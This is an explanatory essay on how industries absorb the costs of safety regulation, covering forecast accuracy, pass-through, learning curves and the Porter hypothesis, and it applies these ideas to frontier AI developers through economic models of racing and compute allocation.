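# How industries adapt to the cost of new safety rules, and what this implies for frontier AI

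## What counts as a compliance cost, and what firms predict

The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit. During the debate over the amendments, industry forecast costs as high as $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150. Officials took the gap as proof that such forecasts are far too high. The trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly replied that the first projections had never been as high as the figures the White House was quoting.

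When a government proposes a rule to protect health, safety or the environment, the firms it covers usually predict heavy costs, and often lost jobs or closures, while the rule's supporters predict much less. Few people check these predictions afterwards. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) did so for 25 rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. They noticed that people who think governments understate costs tend to point to whole programmes, above all Superfund, which began as a plan to clean up a few large toxic waste sites and then grew enormously. People who think governments overstate costs tend to point to the direct expense of obeying single rules, most often those on sulphur dioxide. Both groups can be right about their own examples, so it matters whether a forecast covers a whole programme or only the direct cost of one rule.

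### What goes into the cost

A compliance cost is whatever a firm spends or forgoes to meet a rule, beyond what it would have done without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses much the same definition in its guidelines for its own economists. EPA (2024) also counts the value of any resources that compliance draws away from other uses, even if no one bills the firm for them. A filter that a factory buys is easy to price, but a change to the production process that prevents the pollution in the first place is harder. For a rule about products, the cost is the extra expense of designing and making the compliant version, compared with the version already on sale.

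Harrington and colleagues set out the kinds of cost in a table that they adapted from Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, and they marked which kinds US agencies usually put into their forecasts. These are the main ones that fall on firms and their workers, with an illustration of each:

| Kind of cost | Illustration | In official forecasts? |
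|---|---|---|
| Capital | A scrubber that strips sulphur from a power station's smoke | Yes |
| Operation and maintenance | Power, wages and repairs for the scrubber | Yes |
| Legal work and other transactions | Lawyers' fees for a permit application | Sometimes |
| Management attention | Executives' hours that would have gone into a new product | No |
| Disrupted production | A plant that stands idle while fitters work on it | No |
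| Discouraged investment | An expansion that the firm decides not to build | No |
| Job losses and plant closures | Workers who have to look for new jobs | Sometimes |

In the 1990s, an agency's forecast was mostly an engineer's estimate of equipment and running costs. Agencies left out other costs because nobody had credible data on most of them, and because it often made sense to estimate some kinds only for regulation as a whole, not for one rule at a time. EPA now counts research and development, record-keeping and transaction costs as compliance costs, and it tells its analysts to consider transition costs, such as the cost of searching for new jobs. Its list still has no separate entry for management attention or disrupted production.

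Firms may well be right that official estimates leave items out, but the missing items include savings as well as costs. Harrington and colleagues cite one study of the steel industry in which total costs rose by up to 12 times what firms reported spending on pollution control. A study of 11 industries found a rise of only 0.8 times reported spending, which suggests that savings elsewhere in the plant exceeded the hidden costs. These results are too far apart for anyone to safely apply a single multiplier to a new rule. Some official forecasts do subtract savings. Computerised fuel injection helped carmakers meet emission standards, but it also improved fuel economy and reduced maintenance, so analysts deducted those savings from the cost of the standards.

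Compliance cost is also narrower than social cost, the whole burden that a rule places on society. When a rule raises the price of a product, some buyers go without it. Both they and the sellers lose out, but compliance budgets don't include those losses. EPA accepts compliance cost as a stand-in for social cost only where prices and behaviour will barely change. In economy-wide models, the long-run social cost of US environmental regulation as a whole is 30 to 50 percent higher than direct compliance spending, though Harrington and colleagues caution that nobody has tested models of this type against real outcomes.

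### Forecasts, outcomes and the baseline

An ex ante estimate is a forecast made before the rule takes effect, such as an agency's figure for what scrubbers will cost power companies. An ex post estimate is made after firms have complied, for instance from a survey of what the scrubbers actually cost. Both need a baseline, which EPA (2024) defines in its guidelines as the best assessment of how the world would develop without the rule. If a factory was going to replace its furnace next year anyway, the new furnace is not part of the rule's cost. Neither is equipment that the factory installed under an earlier rule.

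Much of the argument over compliance costs is about the baseline, or what would have happened without the rule, because nobody can observe it. A forecaster has to model what will happen both with and without the rule. A later analyst can observe what happened with the rule but still has to estimate the baseline, so even an ex post figure is partly hypothetical. Sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, would have fallen somewhat without the rule because of railroad deregulation and other unrelated changes. An analyst who overlooks this will overestimate how much cleanup the rule required.

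Unit cost is the cost per plant, per product or per ton of pollution avoided; total cost is the sum over everything the rule covers. The two can miss in opposite directions, as Harrington and colleagues show with an invented industry. An agency expects 100 plants, each of which emits 100 units of pollution a day and must come down to 25, at $200,000 per plant. Here is the forecast beside four ways in which things might turn out:

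| | Forecast | Compliance costs half as much | More plants than expected | Plants cleaner to begin with | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant, before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Daily emissions per plant, after | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20m | $10m | $30m | $20m | $20m |
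| Cost per unit of daily emissions removed | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

If all three differ, the forecast was too high by a factor of two per plant, right in total and a third too low per unit of pollution removed. An industry association, an agency and a campaign group could each quote a true number and still disagree about how accurate the forecast was. The $150 permit price approximates the cost of removing the last ton, not the average ton, and people comparing sulphur dioxide costs have often confused the two.

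A fixed cost does not grow with output or sales. A yearly audit, for example, may cost about the same for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a million. A variable cost grows with output, such as the cost of the materials a scrubber uses up as a power station burns more coal. Fixed costs are harder on small firms, which have fewer units of production to spread them over. A $1 million audit would take 10 percent of revenue at a firm that sells $10 million a year, and 0.1 percent at one that sells $1 billion. EPA notes that virtually all fixed costs become variable given enough years, because firms can replace equipment and change how they produce.

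### Costs, jobs and closures are separate predictions

Industry warnings often combine three claims: that a rule will cost a given sum, that it will destroy jobs or profits, and that firms will leave the market. The cost forecast can be accurate even if the other two claims are wrong, and evidence that would settle one claim is of little use in judging the others.

Testing a cost estimate requires engineering data and records of what firms spent, compared with a baseline. Firms usually know their own options better than the agency does, but their estimates can still be too high because they may not yet have looked for the savings they will find once they put people to work on the problem. They may also deliberately overstate or understate the cost. The economist Kwerel argued in 1977 that firms have reason to understate their costs when they face a fee on each ton of pollution, and to overstate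 them under tradable permits. Harrington and colleagues add that protests often delay a rule, which gives engineers time to find cheaper ways to comply. The original warning then looks exaggerated, although it might have been close to the truth had the rule taken effect at once.

Spending records cannot show how a rule affected profits, because firms may pass part of the cost on to buyers through higher prices. In its chapter on economic impacts, EPA (2024) tells analysts to compare the change in the market price with the change in the cost of production, and then to account for the change in output. If a rule adds $5 to a firm's cost of making each unit and the price rises by $3, the firm earns $2 less on each unit it sells. A competitor whose costs rise by only $2 earns $1 more per unit, and may also win customers.

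Measuring a rule's effect on jobs requires a different comparison, between facilities the rule covers and similar ones it does not. In theory, employment could rise or fall, because higher prices reduce sales and therefore jobs, but compliance work also needs people. Counting layoffs misses some job losses, because firms often shrink by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing anyone. Job losses at one plant can also overstate the industry's losses, because the plant's orders may go to a more efficient rival that hires more workers.

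Exit is the hardest of these claims to check. Managers usually close a plant for several reasons, such as financial distress, a weak market and ageing equipment, and a new rule may be only one more. EPA therefore wants analysts to first assess how likely the plant was to close without the rule, ideally using the plant's own accounts, which outsiders can seldom get. A firm that closes a plant may also be relocating it to somewhere with less strict rules. To find out whether industry has left a country, Jaffe and colleagues looked at net exports of heavily regulated goods, where in the world those goods are made, and where firms build new plants. They found more than a hundred studies of some relevance, but hardly any two addressed the same question.

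### Adaptation and acceptance

Accounts of past rules can easily confuse adaptation with acceptance. Adaptation means that the cost of a rule falls after it takes effect, or that firms absorb the cost and carry on. Acceptance means that firms stop opposing the rule. One small example of adaptation followed a limit that US regulators set in the 1970s on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle. The estimate beforehand was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was in force, farmers took steps to reduce its effect and destroyed three. These figures don't show whether the farmers came to accept the limit.

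Firms may also accept a rule even if the cost of complying hasn't fallen. The chemical company DuPont was conciliatory about the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants and solvents that damage the ozone layer. It owned patents on several promising substitutes, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that it may have seen a chance to increase its market share. On this reasoning, some firms welcome a rule because it will hurt their rivals more. Lobbying, testimony and lawsuits can show whether firms accept a rule, but evidence that they have adapted to it has to come from costs and output. A firm may stop objecting because it has found a cheap way to comply or because the rule gives it an advantage, and a firm that is coping well may keep complaining in the hope of preventing the next rule.

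### Why the question now arises for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. US state bills often identify them by the amount of computation used to train a model, together with a threshold for the cost of that computation or for the company's revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Until recently, few safety rules applied specifically to these firms, so they had few compliance costs to predict. California's governor vetoed an ambitious bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He signed a much lighter one a year later, New York's governor signed another in December 2025, and Illinois has since approved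 a third, while the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome. Legislators on both sides of this dispute now have to judge what such rules cost. Like the economists who studied power stations, they will struggle to establish what companies would have done without the rules. CSIS finds that the bills that became law mirror what the industry was already doing, so the companies may have been going to do some of the required work anyway.

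## Theory: how a firm absorbs a new cost, and when it cannot

When a rule does add to a firm's costs, the firm can raise its prices, accept a lower profit, spend less on other things, change its product or production method, or leave the market. Most firms combine several of these. The choice depends on the firm's customers, its competitors and the type of cost, so a rule that is only a nuisance to one company can ruin another.

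### Raising the price

Pass-through is the share of a new cost that buyers pay through higher prices. In a competitive market, where no single firm can set the price, it depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to a change in price. Economists measure this reaction as an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity that people buy, or that firms offer for sale, when the price changes by 1 percent. Ignoring the minus sign on the demand side, the formula is:

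pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose a product sells for $100 and a rule adds $5 to the cost of making each unit. If the supply elasticity is 1.5 and the demand elasticity is 1, pass-through is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 percent, so the price rises by $3 and sellers bear the other $2. Because the price is 3 percent higher, buyers buy 3 percent less. Sellers keep 2 percent less on each unit after the added cost and, with an elasticity of 1.5, also offer 3 percent less, so the market balances. If buyers had a close substitute and the demand elasticity were 4, the price would rise by only $1.36.

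The formula applies to a cost that every seller bears and that grows with output. A firm that faces the cost alone can pass on very little of it, because its customers can go to a competitor. Firms with unregulated foreign rivals therefore have better grounds for complaint than firms whose rivals must all follow the same rule. A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, doesn't change the cost of making one more unit, so a competitive firm can't raise its price to cover it until other firms have left and supply has shrunk.

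The formula also covers only one product in isolation. *Pass-Through in a Multiproduct World* (Agrawal and Hoyt, 2019) shows that it can be substantially wrong when products are linked, for instance because buyers can replace one with another. If a government taxes only one of the linked products, buyers bear more of the tax than the formula implies. A compliance cost that is the same for every unit works like such a tax, so the formula can be wrong about it in the same way.

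### Lower profit and cuts elsewhere

Any part of the new cost that a firm can't pass on or offset with savings reduces its profit, and its owners also lose the profit on the sales it no longer makes. How long they can tolerate this depends on how much they earned before. A very profitable firm can absorb the loss for years, but one that was barely satisfying its investors may stop replacing worn-out equipment and slowly shrink without announcing a closure.

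Managers can protect profits by cutting other inputs. They may hire fewer people, buy cheaper materials, postpone maintenance or do less research. These cuts don't appear in a survey of compliance spending, and some only move the cost to a later year. Some firms can absorb more of a new cost than others. For example, an employer with the power to hold down wages may be able to pay a higher minimum wage without dismissing anyone.

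### Redesign and learning

Cost forecasts often assume that a firm will add equipment and otherwise carry on as before. Early estimates of the cost of controlling fumes from industrial paint lines, for example, assumed that firms would put a hood over the line. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) recounts that firms instead found ways to get more of the paint onto the product, which reduced both the fumes and the paint they had to buy. Water-based paints then let firms do without fume capture altogether.

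Costs can also fall without a new design, because people get better at work they repeat. The learning curve describes this:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

The exponent b sets the speed of learning. Each time the total number of units doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If the cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling, then 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. A first scrubber that costs $10 million would lead to these costs:

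| Unit | Doublings | Cost | Share of first cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | $10.0m | 100% |
| 2nd | 1 | $8.0m | 80% |
| 4th | 2 | $6.4m | 64% |
| 8th | 3 | $5.12m | 51% |
| 64th | 6 | $2.62m | 26% |

The 20 percent figure is an illustration, and the rate for a new rule could differ. The table also shows that costs fall with the number of units installed, not with time alone. An industry that installs eight scrubbers in a year cuts the cost to about half its initial level, while one that installs three in a decade cuts it to about 70 percent.

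Learning requires someone to repeat much the same task, such as building, installing or running the same type of equipment. Much of the experience from earlier units no longer applies if every plant needs its own design or the regulator keeps changing the requirement. Firms that keep their experience secret learn only from their own units, not from the whole industry's. An AI developer that runs the same safety test on each new model could expect the test to get cheaper. It would learn much less if each model brought a new danger and needed a new test.

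### Leaving the market, and why a large firm may welcome a rule

A firm leaves the market when it no longer expects its sales to cover the costs it could avoid by closing. Fixed compliance costs bring small firms to that point sooner. Suppose a yearly audit costs $1 million, and each customer brings in $50 a year more than it costs to serve them. A company with fewer than 20,000 customers then loses money, even if it serves them as efficiently as a large rival. It will have to leave, and the rival can take over its customers.

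A large firm may therefore favour a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983) make the general argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper. A firm that cuts prices to ruin its rivals loses money immediately and can only hope to earn it back later. If it raises their costs instead, they produce less, the market price rises and the firm gains at once, even if no rival leaves the market. They mention several ways to do this, including exclusive contracts with suppliers, advertising, product standards and government regulation. They note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

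Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small firms that take it as given. Each small firm keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. A rule that raises everyone's costs helps the dominant firm if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost does. The pass-through formula gives the price increase, with the small firms' supply elasticity multiplied by their market share. Suppose the small firms have half the market and a supply elasticity of 2, and customers have a demand elasticity of 1. The weighted supply elasticity is then 1, so half of any increase in the small firms' costs goes into the price. If the rule adds $10 to the cost of each unit they make, the price rises by $5. The dominant firm gains as long as compliance adds less than $5 to its own average cost.

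This calculation applies to costs that grow with output. *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) points out that the traditional theory concentrated on such costs. A fixed cost, such as an audit or a licence fee, has to work differently, by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from entering.

The argument explains why a large firm might support a rule, but it doesn't establish any particular firm's motive. A firm may also support a rule because it thinks the danger is real. The argument also depends on which firms the rule covers. The US state bills on frontier AI apply only above certain thresholds, so their fixed costs fall on the largest companies and not on smaller rivals. A large developer that wanted to raise those rivals' costs would have to argue for lower thresholds.

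### Can a rule pay for itself?

Under what economists call the Porter hypothesis, a well-designed environmental rule can prompt innovation that repays part of the cost of compliance, or even more than all of it. Michael Porter, of Harvard Business School, proposed this in a 1991 essay in *Scientific American* and developed the argument with Claas van der Linde in 1995. It contradicts the assumption made so far that a compliance cost is a loss somebody has to bear.

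Porter and van der Linde argue that firms overlook many such savings because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. This is their answer to the objection that profit-seeking firms should have found the savings already. One of their examples is Green Lights, a voluntary US programme that advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting upgrades that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, but the companies made them only after joining.

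On this view, pollution is usually a sign of waste, since the firm is throwing away material or energy it has paid for. When a rule forces managers to look at their waste, they can find ways to use less. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for violating its water discharge permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that cleans and reuses the water. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000 and would only have met the existing limits. The new system saved more than $115,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about two years, and the cleaner water also improved the plating. Regulations required Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, and it spent $250,000 on a new process that made the ponds unnecessary and saved $2.4 million a year.

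Porter and van der Linde argue that a strict rule can cost less than a lax one. A firm can satisfy a lax rule by adding a filter, which only adds expense, but a strict rule may force it to rethink the whole process and find savings. They say this depends on regulators leaving the choice of method to industry and encouraging continuous improvement. Early regulation can also help firms sell their new technology abroad, but only if other countries adopt similar standards. American expertise in cleaning up abandoned waste sites, for example, is worth little abroad if no other country requires the same cleanup.

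Much of their evidence consists of individual cases, which they acknowledge don't prove that firms can always innovate. They also cite a study by INFORM, an environmental research organisation, of 181 measures to reduce waste at 29 chemical plants. Only one raised net costs. But the study covered measures the plants had adopted, so it can't show how often a rule would have forced a plant into something unprofitable. The plants also cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation.

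Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with what firms spend on pollution control. By their figures, as reported in the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the estimated savings came to less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde object that studies of compliance costs leave out the benefits of innovation. This may explain part of the gap, but the true savings would have to be more than 50 times the estimate to cover the full $102 billion.

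The two sides also disagree about what else firms could do with the money and time. Engineers who redesign a process to meet a rule can't spend the same hours on a better product, and critics argue that the better product might have earned more. Porter and van der Linde think this unlikely, because firms have paid so little attention to environmental innovation that easy gains remain. If they are right, those gains should become harder to find as firms become more experienced, so later rules may bring smaller gains than the early examples suggest.

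Economists now distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is that regulation prompts innovation. Later tests have mostly supported it, since stricter environmental rules tend to go with more research and more patents on cleaner technology. The strong version, that the innovation repays the full cost and leaves the firm more competitive, has much less support because the measured savings are usually too small. It is therefore reasonable to expect innovation to reduce the cost of a new rule, but not to eliminate it.

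### When safety costs a developer its place in a race

A frontier AI developer may face a loss that an ordinary manufacturer doesn't. If it holds back a model for safety reasons, it loses revenue or competitive position in the meantime. It can't recover a lost lead by raising prices, and it may never recover it at all. Several economists and political scientists have built models of this problem. Their results follow from assumptions about how developers compete and how dangerous AI is, so they are a different kind of evidence from real pauses by developers.

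Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that rival developers each buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss. The two outputs follow these equations:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

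safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure productivity, while α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The important term is θ, which describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

Their main result is that when the price of compute rises equally for identical developers, a disaster becomes less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5 and every developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, safety falls by 29 percent when θ is 2, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. More expensive compute slows this down and makes everyone safer. When θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises safety by 19 percent, so a higher price makes a disaster more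 likely.

Subsidising a single developer may also make the race more dangerous if the subsidy is small. If the subsidy is so large that nobody else can compete, the favoured developer can stop worrying about its rivals and spend on safety. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them, and they studied prices and subsidies, not safety rules. Even so, their main result gives reason to doubt that a cost is good for safety as long as all developers have to pay it.

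Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines a limit on research speed that applies to every developer. The model follows three identical developers from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research, which makes models more powerful. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Reaching the second point earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three stand to gain.

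If one developer slows down, it removes only a third of the danger that would disappear if all three did, but it alone falls behind. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the total of the monthly risks, by at least this much:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a gain is worth if it comes a month later. κ is the strength of the contest, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The first part comes to 0.75 percent and the second to 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. If a rule slows all three developers equally, none falls behind, so the industry as a whole gains from another month of delay if that month reduces the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

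The difference has a large effect on the results:

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on who arrives first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One developer slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the two others | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
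| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three developers slows down alone, risk falls by only about a quarter as much as it would if the same restriction applied to all three. A voluntary agreement wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Even under a binding rule, a developer could improve its odds by secretly moving faster, so someone would have to check how each company uses its compute.

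The figures deserve much less weight than the comparison between one developer's restraint and a common rule. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the competition so that the developers would put half of their compute into capability research. The model therefore calculates how strong competition would have to be to produce the race that Gan assumed, rather than predicting that developers will race. If the race has a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

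A rule that raises safety spending without limiting speed does less in this model. If every developer has to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, each moves the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, and concludes that the accord won't slow the race. But the developers in this scenario can leave no compute for their customers because the model leaves out the income customers bring in. Real companies that need this income would have less compute to move into capability research.

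Even if every developer obeys a rule, each has to take the extra compute for safety from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The paper models a single developer rather than a race, and uses a 12-month limit on any delay in place of a rival. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent for customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their service for a while but delays no new model, whereas taking it from capability research makes better models arrive later. Because the developer keeps adding chips, the delay is fairly small. With the research share halved, work that would have taken 18 months takes 22.

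Gan then limits the total loss of service to 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the period. Within that limit, customers could give up enough compute to raise the safety share from 5 to almost 15 percent throughout. Using more of the safety compute early works better still and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point. The poorer service is a form of pass-through to customers that would not appear in a record of prices.

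Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research causes the smaller loss depends on how much of the research compute customers can use once the research is finished. If they can use most of it, they lose more from a late finish than from giving up some service now. If they can't, slowing the research causes the smaller loss. The answer also depends on how the developer divides its compute at the start, because a developer that puts more into research loses less time for each percentage point it takes away. Gan finds that taking compute from research causes the smaller loss once research uses more than about 64 percent of the total. According to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on compute went to uses other than paying customers.

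## Official cost forecasts compared with what rules later cost

Redesign and learning should make many rules cheaper than expected, because officials usually price the equipment that exists when they write the rule. To test this, researchers need the agency's original forecast and a later estimate of the same costs once the rule is in effect, and few rules have both. Agencies have little reason to check their old forecasts, since doing so takes staff time and may embarrass them, so independent researchers have made most of the detailed comparisons.

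### Twenty-five rules

Harrington and colleagues found their 25 rules by searching the literature and consulting more than 50 experts. Each rule needed a cost forecast from an agency with real expertise in cost analysis and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an academic or another independent analyst. Some experts thought such evidence existed for other rules, but the researchers couldn't find it. They excluded industry forecasts because they wanted to test the regulators' own figures. Of the 25 rules, 18 came from EPA and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries.

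The later studies measured costs in too many different ways for anyone to average the errors, so the researchers sorted the forecasts into groups. They called a forecast accurate if the later cost fell within the forecast's own error range, or within 25 percent of it where the agency had given a single figure. The entries in their appendix add up as follows:

| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
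|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, all 25 rules | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit cost, all 25 rules | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Unit cost, 18 EPA and OSHA rules | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unit cost, 7 state and foreign rules | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction in pollution or other harm, all 25 rules | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Harrington and colleagues report six underestimates of total cost in their abstract, but their detailed results contain only two, and six is the number of underestimates of unit cost. The two rules whose total cost was underestimated were both small. One banned the pesticide aldicarb, and the other set a safety standard for the powered platforms that builders use on tall buildings.

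The two federal agencies were as likely to underestimate unit costs as to overestimate them, but their forecasts of total cost were too high for ten of the 18 rules and too low for only two. This was in large part because they expected the rules to reduce pollution or exposure more than they did. In those cases, the rules cost less than forecast but also achieved smaller reductions. Total-cost forecasts improved over time. All five from before 1981, when the White House tightened its review of new rules, were too high. Of the 13 later ones, five were too high, four were accurate and two were too low.

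### Why the forecasts missed

The best-known explanation is unforeseen technology. An agency often has to show that firms can meet a rule, so it prices a method already in use and ignores possible cheaper ones. When OSHA limited formaldehyde in 1987, it expected metal foundries to spend $11.4 million a year, largely on ventilation and enclosures. The foundries could switch to existing low-formaldehyde materials instead, and spent about $6 million. Analysts also failed to foresee a new process for making vinyl chloride plastic and some substitutes for CFCs. But new technology can also fall short of expectations. OSHA expected new smelting methods to help lead producers meet a 1978 limit. The only US smelter that used one of them went bankrupt, and another method was still not ready in the 1990s.

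Some forecasts were also too high because their baselines were wrong. Before OSHA's 1972 asbestos rule, the agency's consultant assumed that workers were breathing much more asbestos than they were, and so estimated twice the true cost of compliance. For a limit on cotton dust, analysts overestimated the number of plants and workers it would affect. Textile firms then modernised their mills to keep up with foreign competitors, which made dust much cheaper to control. They spent about $83 million a year instead of the $280 million that OSHA had forecast, but some of the difference came from this modernisation, which had little to do with the rule.

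In other cases firms saved money by not fully complying. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to protect workers from coke oven fumes. In a later survey, the companies reported spending only $5 million to $7 million, even though the unit cost was higher than forecast. Incomplete compliance was a major reason for the lower spending. After OSHA's lead rule, firms relied on protective gear and hygiene instead of cleaning the air in their plants. By 1994 they had spent $20 million on equipment, against a forecast of $150 million, but lead in the air was still above the legal limit.

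Total spending can hide this. In the invented industry of 100 plants, suppose every plant spends the expected $200,000 but cuts its daily emissions only to 50 units instead of 25. The total is still $20 million, so the forecast looks accurate, but removing each unit has cost $4,000 instead of $2,667. Now suppose half of the plants ignore the rule and spend nothing. The total falls to $10 million, and the forecast looks twice too high, just as it would if engineers had halved the cost at every plant.

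A fourth cause is that agencies weaken rules after estimating their cost. Officials often propose a strict rule and expect to relax it once companies have commented. One study of 12 rules found that all 12 were changed in ways that cut costs during this process. Agencies make some changes only days before publication and without their economists, so the published forecast may still describe the stricter rule, while the actual cost is that of the weaker one. Harrington and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence of how often this happens.

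Some forecasts were meant to estimate the highest likely cost rather than the average. The EPA office that set limits on industrial wastewater routinely took this approach, and a high figure can help an agency defend a rule in court. Forecasts can also end up near the maximum unintentionally, because agencies rely on figures from companies that haven't yet looked for savings, and because firms use the technology the agency had in mind only if they can't find anything cheaper.

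Finally, companies have a strong reason to point out a forecast that is much too low, but nobody has the same reason to complain about one that is much too high. This may help explain why rules differ from public works, which usually cost more than promised. An agency and its building contractor both want the project to go ahead, so neither wants to draw attention to rising costs. Harrington and colleagues admit they are still puzzled that new technology rarely seems to make public works cheaper than forecast, as it should if it so reliably does this for rules.

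### Sulphur dioxide

The sulphur dioxide programme is the most famous example of a forecast that was too high. By early 1999 permits cost a tenth of the highest industry estimate, and in 1997 they had sold for only about $75 a ton. The official forecast was much closer. The programme had a first phase from 1995 and a stricter second phase from 2000, and the consulting firm ICF estimated the cost of both in 1990:

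| | 1990 forecast | Estimates from the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, cost per year | $450–860 million | $726–832 million |
| First phase, cost of removing the last ton | $199–226 | $180 |
| Second phase, cost per year by 2010 | $1.6–5.3 billion | $1.0–1.8 billion |
| Second phase, cost of removing the last ton | $564–740 | $276–498 |

The total cost of the first phase was within the range ICF had forecast. The later figures for the second phase are also forecasts, because that phase hadn't started when they were made. The economist Dallas Burtraw thought the right comparison for permits was between a forecast of $250 and an actual price of about $125, which would make the error twofold rather than tenfold.

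Several things lowered the cost. Scrubbers removed about 95 percent of the sulphur instead of the expected 80 to 85 percent, and broke down less often. Power companies found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, while analysts had assumed 5 percent. Permit trading encouraged such experiments, because a company could sell any permits it saved. But railroad deregulation had also made low-sulphur coal from the western states much cheaper to transport. Deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the rule.

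Researchers still disagree about whether the official forecast was too high. In one study, almost a quarter of the generating units weren't using the cheapest way to comply in 2002, partly because of state politics. The second phase therefore cost more than the cheapest solution in the model, so Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, lists its forecast as an underestimate. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, conclude that the forecasts of unit cost were probably too high for both phases, but find the forecast of total cost roughly accurate for the first few years. These judgments can all be correct because they compare different costs with different benchmarks.

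### A forecast that was far too low

The US renewable fuel standard is the clearest example of an official cost forecast that was too low. A 2007 law requires fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel and to prove it with tradable credits. The price of a credit is an upper limit on how much the rule adds to wholesale fuel prices. In 2013 and again in 2014, it rose to as much as 15 times EPA's cost estimate. Speculation probably caused some of this increase, but Morgenstern reports that average and median credit prices also implied costs well above the forecast.

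EPA had relied on a single projection of fuel prices, in which petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, so replacing petrol with ethanol would save a lot of money. But the two prices stayed close together. EPA also expected large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but producers never managed to make it on a commercial scale. Suppliers had to use more biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol instead, and there were already limits on how much ethanol they could blend into ordinary petrol. Credit prices fell only after EPA announced that it would lower the required amounts.

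A forecaster who counts on a new technology can therefore be as wrong as one who ignores it. EPA had to adjust this rule afterwards, and the delay was expensive for refiners and drivers. Morgenstern suggests that ambitious rules include a safety valve that automatically relaxes the requirement if the cost rises too far.

### What other surveys found

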